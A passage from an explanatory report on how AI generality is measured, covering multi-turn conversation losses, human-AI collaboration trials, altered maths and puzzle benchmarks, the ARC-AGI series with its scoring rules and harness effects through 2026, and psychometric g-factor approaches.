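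Laban and colleagues think their simulation understates the problem, because real users wander off the subject and may never supply all the facts. The simulation could also overstate the problem, because a real person who hears "three hours" may object that the snowballs are melting, whereas the simulated user moved on to the next piece. The researchers also did not tell the models to expect an incomplete request or encourage them to ask questions.

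### Newer models and attempted repairs

The models in that experiment are now old, but Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models, including some from 2026. All five still lost points on a scale of 0 to 100: GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Of the two OpenAI models, Luna's loss was a little under a third smaller than GPT-4o's. Grok had the best score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a ranking based on single questions can be wrong for conversation. Li and colleagues did not test Astra.

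They also tested how much the models' own earlier replies lowered their scores. In finished conversations, they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by about 22 points for software commands and fell by about 13 for programming, where earlier drafts presumably contain useful work. Among tasks marked simply right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

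In a finer-grained version of the experiment, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements are luck, because a model that failed once may succeed on a second attempt even if nothing is changed. The researchers checked this on 40 conversations with Qwen and found that replacing a reply still beat rerunning the conversation by about 8 points. A model's early replies can therefore mislead it later, but deleting all of them does not solve the problem.

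Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before answering, does not solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that retrieval improved answers to questions that require combining several facts, but that systems still did worse when a question was spread over several messages than when it came in one. The drop occurred with every retrieval method and was largest with the best one.

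Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that this loss occurs because user and model misunderstand each other's intentions, not because the model lacks ability, and they report a method that substantially reduces it. But working out what someone wants, and noticing when one doesn't yet know, are abilities too. By the Levels of AGI definition, a model that guesses when it should ask for help lacks a relevant ability, even if it can do all the arithmetic required.

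It may not be hard to train models to follow instructions spread over several messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used two copies of each model, giving one the complete instruction and the other the same instruction in pieces, and trained the second to behave like the first. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. If further training can nearly close the gap in small models, the gap is poor evidence that language models need to be replaced with a different kind of machine. The result does not establish how well the trained models would cope with people who contradict themselves or change their minds.

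### Chatbots, patients and doctors

Information also arrives in pieces in medicine, where the stakes are higher. A written exam question contains the relevant symptoms, but a patient may not know which ones matter and may mention the important one last or not at all.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on first questions and 59.0 on the next ones, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. Unlike Laban's test, this one did not compare the same task in two forms, so the drop in scores may partly reflect harder follow-up questions rather than the effect of conversation.

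Tests with simulated users or recorded questions leave out how real people respond to what a chatbot tells them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford in which members of the public used chatbots on medical scenarios. The weak point in such a setting is the exchange between the person and the model. The person can leave out a symptom that the model would have recognised, or pick the wrong condition when the model has listed the right one among several. In both cases, the model might have scored full marks on the same scenario as a written question. An exam score is therefore a poor guide to whether people are safer with the chatbot than without it, and a bad result when the public uses a model doesn't show that the model lacks medical knowledge.

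Professional training does not remove the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians who assess skin conditions in their work each answered 16 questions with help from a model. They were not told in the invitation that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they should not have. Both can happen because a doctor who always followed a model that is right 86% of the time would score 86%, which might well be an improvement, while repeating all its mistakes.

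### Pairs compared with their better half

Because of that arithmetic, researchers distinguish two kinds of success in joint work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many experiments, uses "augmentation" for cases where a person with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" for cases where the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose a person gets 60% of a set of questions right, a model gets 80%, and together they get 75%. This is a large augmentation but not synergy, and anyone who cared only about getting the answers right would have done better to use the model alone.

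On average, the experiments in the meta-analysis showed no synergy, and the typical pair did worse than its better member would have done alone. Much of this research concerns systems that recommend a decision, perhaps with a confidence level or an explanation, which the person then accepts or rejects. To beat the better partner at such a task, the person has to recognise which of the model's recommendations are wrong, and that can be as hard as the task itself. The average therefore partly reflects how well people judge advice. The meta-analysis also covers research from before mid-2024, when most of the systems could not hold much of a conversation.

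Programming is a fairer test of partnership, because the person and the system can pass work back and forth. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. When allowed AI, most programmers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

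Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer than they would have without it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, such as the size and quality standards of the projects and the programmers' previous experience with the tools. An assistant that has to be told about a project is less useful to someone who has known it for five years, and that person can lose more time checking the assistant's work. A newcomer to the same project might have gained time. The figure does not apply to current systems, since the trial ended in June 2025 and agents have changed a great deal since.

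The more lasting lesson is that the programmers, who were experts judging their own work, got even the direction of the effect wrong. Goertzel may well be right that Astra works faster than he does, but measured times would be better evidence than his impression.

### Skill at working with AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to determine whether good results came from a good model or a good user, which a comparison of averages cannot show. They analysed 667 people's answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People worked first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

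Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method from exam design. The chance of a right answer rises with a person's ability and falls with the difficulty of the question, and a statistical model estimates both from everybody's answers. They gave each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. Using two abilities predicted the answers clearly better than using one, so the two do not always go together. In the group whose solo ability they could measure best, the correlation between θ and κ was 0.64. Even allowing for statistical uncertainty, at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to solo ability.

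People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for the small Llama model alone. People's scores rose by an estimated 24 percentage points when they worked with GPT-4o and 16 when they worked with Llama. They improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so copying cannot explain all of the gain. Some of it could come from explaining the problem, which can help people solve it whoever is listening.

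Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment as a check. In that experiment, 1,621 people received a recommendation and an explanation from an AI but could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The contrast fits the idea that conversation lets people catch errors they would miss in one-way advice, though the two experiments also used different tasks, models and people. Being able to reply may also explain part of the disagreement with the meta-analysis, which drew heavily on studies of one-way advice.

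Llama did worse alone than the average person, but people did considerably better with its help. It was therefore a useful partner without being very capable, much as a chess engine can be a useful partner without being general. A partner only needs to supply something useful at the right moment, since the person can choose the question, spot the nonsense and decide when to stop.

Joint results can also hide differences between models. GPT-4o beat Llama by 32 points when each worked alone, but people's gains from working with them differed by only 8 points, and the uncertainty was large enough that there might have been no difference. People had made up for much of the weaker model's deficit. It would have been hard to tell from the joint results alone which model was more capable, let alone closer to AGI.

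Failures are also hard to explain. When a person and a model do badly together, the model may be weak, the user may have left something out, or the software may have made the model's work tedious to check. Researchers can narrow down the cause by keeping the people, tasks and software the same and changing only the model. Any difference in results then comes from the model, at least for those tasks. To assess generality, they would have to repeat the comparison on many kinds of work, including some that neither the person nor the model had done before.

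Perspective-taking made some people better at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann looked in people's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew or needed to know. People who did this more had higher κ but not higher θ, and the quality of the AI's replies rose and fell with a person's perspective-taking from moment to moment. The person was doing work that a human colleague would share.

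An AI that met Morris and colleagues' standard for a collaborator would adapt to each user. Its help should then vary from one person to another in ways that the two abilities and the difficulty of the question do not explain. Riedl and Weidmann looked for this pattern with GPT-4o and a small Llama model, both from 2024, and did not find it. They suggest that people were adapting to the AI but it was not adapting to them. The result might be different if behaviour like Astra's question to the job-seeker turns out to be common.

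## Tests on unfamiliar problems

When a person and a model work together, the person may supply whatever is new in the work. To test whether a model can handle something new by itself, researchers give it problems it is unlikely to have seen, because it may have memorized the answers to familiar ones. When test questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data, researchers call it contamination.

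The easiest way to guard against memorised answers is to alter a known problem, for example by changing its numbers. A system that has memorised the original answer should then get the problem wrong, unless it has also learned the method. Inventing a new kind of problem takes more work but makes memorisation less useful.

### Altered school mathematics

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested 25 language models on altered problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. The models generally did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to some problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice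 Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main experiment on 20 of the same models. A hard question stays hard when the names change, so 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. They therefore accounted for each question's difficulty when estimating whether a model was less likely to get the new versions right. The change in performance was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models.

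Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions had larger numbers than the originals, which the Apple researchers had said was not a significant problem. Once they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The remaining failures had various causes. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, stopped doing worse on the new versions when it could write a short program to do the calculations, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Google's gemma-2b improved when the worked examples listed the known quantities first, which suggests that it had been mixing up what each number referred to. Only two models seemed to be simply repeating patterns from their training data.

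The broad conclusion drawn in 2024 was therefore premature, but there is still evidence for the effect. Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, when about one would be expected to by chance. Drops that were not significant may also be real, because a model that gets 80% of the 100 original questions right has a sampling error of about four percentage points, which could hide a modest decline. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant remarks, and they tested only old models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Neither study provides much evidence about the systems of late 2026.

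### The "Illusion of Thinking"

Some of the same Apple researchers tried another approach in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). They used puzzles they could make harder step by step without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

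"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compared reasoning models, such as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with similar models that answer directly. On easy puzzles the direct models did as well or better, and on moderately hard ones the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

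Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The models had to list every move, and 15 disks need 32,767 moves. Even at two tokens a move, the list would exceed Claude's limit of 64,000 tokens. In another puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river under rules about who could be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the models still got zero for not solving it. Lawsen also reported that models did well with 15 disks when they could write a program that produces the moves. Lawsen later described the reply as partly a joke and admitted errors in it, but the point about the impossible puzzles is correct.

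The token limit does not explain all the failures, since the models were already failing at around ten disks, when the list of moves would still have fitted. But even a small chance of error on each move makes a mistake likely over a long list, as it does in an agent's long tasks. A solver who fully understood the method but got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the ten-disk puzzle only about 36% of the time.

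The better evidence that the models relied on memory came from short puzzles. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly, yet it failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The Apple researchers suggested that the Tower of Hanoi is common on the internet and larger river crossings are rare. Lack of space and the length of the answer cannot explain the difference, though the river crossing also has more complicated rules.

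### Coloured grids

François Chollet guarded against memorisation by making every problem different. His puzzles, which he published in 2019 with his definition of intelligence and which are now called ARC-AGI-1, consist of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies the rule to a new grid. The rule might be, for example, to fill in every enclosed shape.

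Language models' scores on ARC-AGI rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It had trained on the public practice puzzles but was scored on hidden ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. People spend about five minutes on one of its puzzles, compared with half a minute on the earlier kind. The winning entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the hidden puzzles at a cost of 20 cents each, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

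Developers can train a model for the test even though every puzzle is different. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the next test in the series, describes how this could work. A model invents new puzzles of the same kind, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the hidden test puzzles contain little that is new to the model. The foundation thinks something like this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours.

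By December 2026, the best systems had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in that year's competition scored above 85% on the hidden puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, which is higher than the previous year's winning percentage. That model is thousands of times smaller than a leading language model and presumably can do nothing else, so a moderately good score on ARC-AGI-2 is no sign of generality.

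### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small computer games. The player sees a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The instructions to a model read "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and explain how to submit a move, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

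In the game cd82, for instance, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint or pours paint from it. The player has to discover what each key does, guess that the pattern in the top left corner is the target to copy, and work out which way to turn the container before dipping it. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that such a game tests:

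- exploration, or acting in order to find things out
- modelling, or turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next
- goal-setting, or recognising what is worth aiming for when nobody has said
- planning and execution, which includes changing the plan when something unexpected happens

Critics of the *Nature* Comment said a purely responsive Oracle would not show goal-setting. ARC-AGI-3 tests a limited form of this ability, because the player always knows that a winning position exists.

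The designers tried to leave out anything a player could have learned from books. The games contain no words, digits, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, that some things are inside others and that certain objects pursue aims. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also had a program press keys at random up to a million times, to make sure that luck alone would not get a player past the introductory levels.

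Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, which requires sending the games to the developers' servers and creates a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanisms, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the coloured grids.

### How the scoring works

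The score depends on how many moves a player makes as well as on whether it wins. Thinking is free, and only actions that affect the game count. For each level that an AI system completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human figure is 20 moves and the system takes 25, it scores (20/25)² = 64%. If the human figure is 10 and the system takes 100, it scores 1%. Squaring is meant to penalize blind trial and error more heavily. In official tests, though, a system must stop after five times the human number of moves, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, so a level ordinarily earns either at least 4% or nothing.

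A system that uses fewer moves than people can now score up to 115% on a level, whereas the limit was originally 100%. (The formula in the technical report applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the report's text and the current rules both give 115%.) The extra credit can offset a slightly inefficient level in the same game.

Each level is weighted by its number, so level 1 has a weight of one, level 2 a weight of two, and so on. In a game with five levels, the last counts for a third of the score and the first for a fifteenth. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A system that finishes only the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however well it plays. The final result is the average score over all the games.

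This makes the percentages easy to misread. A system that completed every level of every game in twice as many moves as people would score 25%, while one that completed three of five levels in as many moves as people and then got stuck would score 40%.

The human figure has changed too. At launch it was the second-best result among ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, because one player's lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody could match by reasoning. In April ARC Prize switched to the "upper median" of the players who finished the level, which is the middle result, or the slower of the middle two when the number of players is even.

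Suppose four people finish a level in 20, 24, 30 and 50 moves. The original standard would be 24 moves and the new one is 30, so a system that takes 30 moves now scores 100% instead of 64%. The ordinary median is 27. When ARC Prize reports how often a system needed fewer moves than people did, it describes the human figure simply as the median of those who finished. By that measure, a system that took 28 moves would do worse than the typical human finisher, although it would score over 100% on the level.

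### What "100% for humans" means

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people fully solved each game on their first attempt. The designers tested about 500 members of the public on 414 candidate games and revised or dropped those that too few people could finish, so the 100% figure follows from how they chose the games.

Individuals did much worse. ARC Prize lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are the easy ones. Of those attempts, 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. Only two of 14 people finished the game bp35, while all ten who tried r11l finished it. OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48% under the official rule. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* likewise argued that the human figure for the previous test should be about 53% instead of 100%.

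momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, went further and called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", or choosing an analysis for the result it gives. The complaint about the human figure is fair. The scoring rule, however, can't explain why the machines did so badly. Because of the limit on moves, dropping the square could have multiplied a score by about five at most, so a system with 0.5% would still have had no more than about 2.5%. The early models did badly because they hardly ever got past the first levels.

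### From 0.5% to 62.7%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best-scoring commercial model at the launch in March 2026, scored 0.50%. A much simpler program from Tufa Labs had won a trial competition on an early version in August 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to learn which actions would change the picture. It had no information about goals and relied on informed search. The games were different, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they show that a system can earn points here without anything like general intelligence.

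In May, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 recorded games played by two newer models. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. AI programs compared the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person checked the findings. Three kinds of failure were common.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but never turned this into a rule it could use. By the sixth move in the painting game, Opus had identified that one key rotated the container and another applied paint. It never combined these actions to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

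Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Its training data contained nothing like ls20, and it fell back on the closest match. This is an unusual form of contamination because the training data lowered the score.

A model could win a level without learning from it. In the game ka59, Opus finished level 1 in 37 moves while mistakenly treating clicks as teleporting its character. Level 2 required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

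In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous" for a model that could do research mathematics. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under similar conditions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote itself compact notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. It recorded where the objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in which order, in phrases such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Astra was turning its observations into usable rules, which the models in the May study had failed to do.

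### Two harnesses

The 62.7% figure comes from what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness, which carries the model's visible reply forward to the next turn, so the model can use it for notes, but discards its private reasoning. Astra scored 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the private reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

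OpenAI had complained about the first arrangement five weeks before Astra's release. Its account, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), says that GPT-5.6 Sol was given its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out each game afresh on every move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest part was also removed. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retained the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarised a long record instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The official score of 7.8% comes from the harder hidden games, so it is not the baseline for this increase.

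That account also casts doubt on part of the May study. When a model drops a correct idea and returns to a wrong one, it may be unable to hold on to a theory, or the software may have deleted the reasoning that supported the correct idea. ARC Prize attributed the failures to the models, but some probably resulted from the combination of model and software.

The results with Astra at different settings point the same way. Users can choose how much reasoning it does before each reply.

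| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra reasoning helps Astra little when its memory is intact. Without that memory, the amount of reasoning matters a great deal, and a little is worse than none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, the left-hand column partly measures how much of its thinking a model writes in the visible reply.

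Astra's harness can't fully explain its 99.9% score, because GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. The difference must be due largely to the model, although Constantin (2026) credited the harness instead in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

ARC Prize had reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some and let them see only three of the public games. One harness, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its designers had evidently built knowledge of certain games into the software, so the score measured their intelligence rather than the model's. ARC Prize concluded that official tests should use the same plain set-up for everyone, and that a true AGI would not need task-specific help.

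Retained memory is a different sort of help because it contains nothing about ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI also uses it for ordinary work in ChatGPT and Codex. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that good general ideas from harnesses would be built into commercial models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so taking away a system's memory between moves makes for a less fair test of whether it can learn an unfamiliar game as people do.

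The argument for the common harness is that it lets companies' models compete on equal terms. Providers' own memory features are hidden, so outsiders can't tell exactly what they contribute. ARC Prize also says that the Standard harness supplies everything needed to solve the games and that deciding what to write down is part of the task, and it believes a future AGI should manage under those conditions. However, a person with severe amnesia can also manage better by keeping better notes, and few people would call that a test of how well someone learns.

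Both results are therefore valid, but the 99.9% is better evidence about the system that people use, while the 62.7% is better for comparing models under one set of rules. ARC Prize now publishes both. It also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, fight, predict patrols, and check its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together.

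### The results at the end of 2026

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and also mentioned users' complaints about the model's faults. The table shows the leading scores through the year. The December figures are from Faisal's account of the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

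| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The choice of harness changes the ranking. Under the common rules, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points. Google's Gemini trails GPT-6.2 Astra by more than 20 points on the Standard harness, but by less than three when each model uses its own memory features.

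The annual competition tests something else, because entrants can design systems specifically for these games. Their programs must run without internet access on modest hardware, and winners must publish them. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen came second. No one has won the $700,000 grand prize. The year's two competitions drew 8,466 teams.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strongest entries, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours. The entry used a freely available Chinese model, compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The agent made a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files it could consult later. No single component explained the result. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, though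 one version had extra training on recordings of the agent at work.

A free model running on one graphics card could do most of the hidden games less than nine months after the best commercial models had scored under 1%. Much of the difference came from a person's design, including deciding what the agent should write down. By the foundation's reasoning, this makes the entry weaker evidence about general intelligence than Astra's score, because OpenAI did not make its memory features for these games.

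### What the games cost

Astra's best runs cost $18,817 with the Provider Adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness, or about $342 and $475 per game across 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

Because most human attempts failed, the fair comparison is between Astra's cost and the cost of a game that a person solved. At the 42% success rate on the public games, that was about $35 in pay, which made Astra roughly ten times as expensive as a person. The ratio would be somewhat lower if people fail the harder hidden games more often. ARC Prize also calculated that electricity equivalent to a human brain's energy use would cost 0.067 cents a game. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's bill, which is a retail price that has to cover chips, buildings and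 OpenAI's margin.

More memory improved the runs and made them more efficient. In the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

The number of moves Astra needed surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even a machine able to finish the games to need many more than people. With the Provider Adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize now says that progress is more all-or-nothing, with leading models using about as few moves as a person once they have worked out how a game works.

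The foundation counts the result as progress toward generalisation because Astra worked out the rules and goals of games it had not seen, without being told them. It stops short of calling this AGI, mainly because the games are small, with fixed rules and definite endings, and because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The foundation had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

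That position is consistent, because a system that is not an AGI could still pass a test that any AGI must pass. It is harder to reconcile with ARC Prize's announcement in the spring. When it released the human data, ARC Prize wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and "This dataset is the receipt." The gap that supported this claim has since closed, at least for systems that keep their own memory, so anyone who still denies that AGI exists needs other evidence.

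The test has other limits, which the foundation discusses less. Counting moves measures how much experience a system needs within a game, but Chollet's definition also considers what the system already knew. Astra's training included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and OpenAI has not published what else was in it. If the training included thousands of invented puzzle games, the hidden games would have been more familiar to Astra than to visitors at the San Francisco test centre. The foundation considers such preparation a distortion and tries to discount it, but can't inspect the training data. The jump from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months could reflect either a more general ability to learn or good practice material.

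Learning the rules of a game is also only a small part of human learning. A successful human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game typically takes eight minutes. Nothing in the test resembles the months it takes to become useful in a new job, where goals conflict, rules change and a mistake may not be noticed until the following year.

Each test in the series has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test whether a system can come up with new ideas, while the earlier puzzles only required it to discover rules someone else had made.

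## Scores across batteries of tests

The 135 games of ARC-AGI-3 all test much the same few abilities. Psychologists instead assess a person's intelligence with a battery, a set of short tests that might cover vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and spatial puzzles. Some AI researchers have adapted this method to machines. Others have analysed models' existing scores on popular benchmarks the way psychologists analyse people's scores.

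### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Later researchers found the same pattern across cultures and many kinds of tests. It is one of the most striking findings in psychology, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence*.

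Because the scores rise and fall together, one number can summarise many of them. Statisticians look for the weighted total that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between people, and call it the general factor, or *g*. How much it accounts for depends on the correlations between tests, which run from 0 (no connection) to 1 (perfect agreement) when they are positive. If every pair among *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the general factor's share of the differences is

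(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

When ten tests are unrelated, the first principal component explains 10% of the variance in scores, rising to 55% if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual figure for people as 40–60%.

Spearman's model had only two levels, the general factor and the individual tests. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which most modern intelligence tests follow, puts a level of broad abilities between them. These include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (using acquired knowledge), processing speed and short-term memory. Psychologists disagree about which broad ability is closest to *g*. According to *More than just 1 g*, the standard view is that fluid reasoning is closest.

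They also disagree about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with the efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that any two tests correlate because they share some of them. According to a more recent theory, abilities help each other grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. If either of the last two theories is right, *g* is a good summary of a person's scores, but there is no single faculty behind it.

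Whatever its cause, *g* predicts success at school and at work, and general factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95. A psychologist can therefore test a modest sample of a person's abilities and make a fair guess about the rest.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and in its skill at each. To score AI systems against this definition, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to divide those abilities into ten domains worth ten points each. It grades two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

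| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
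| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
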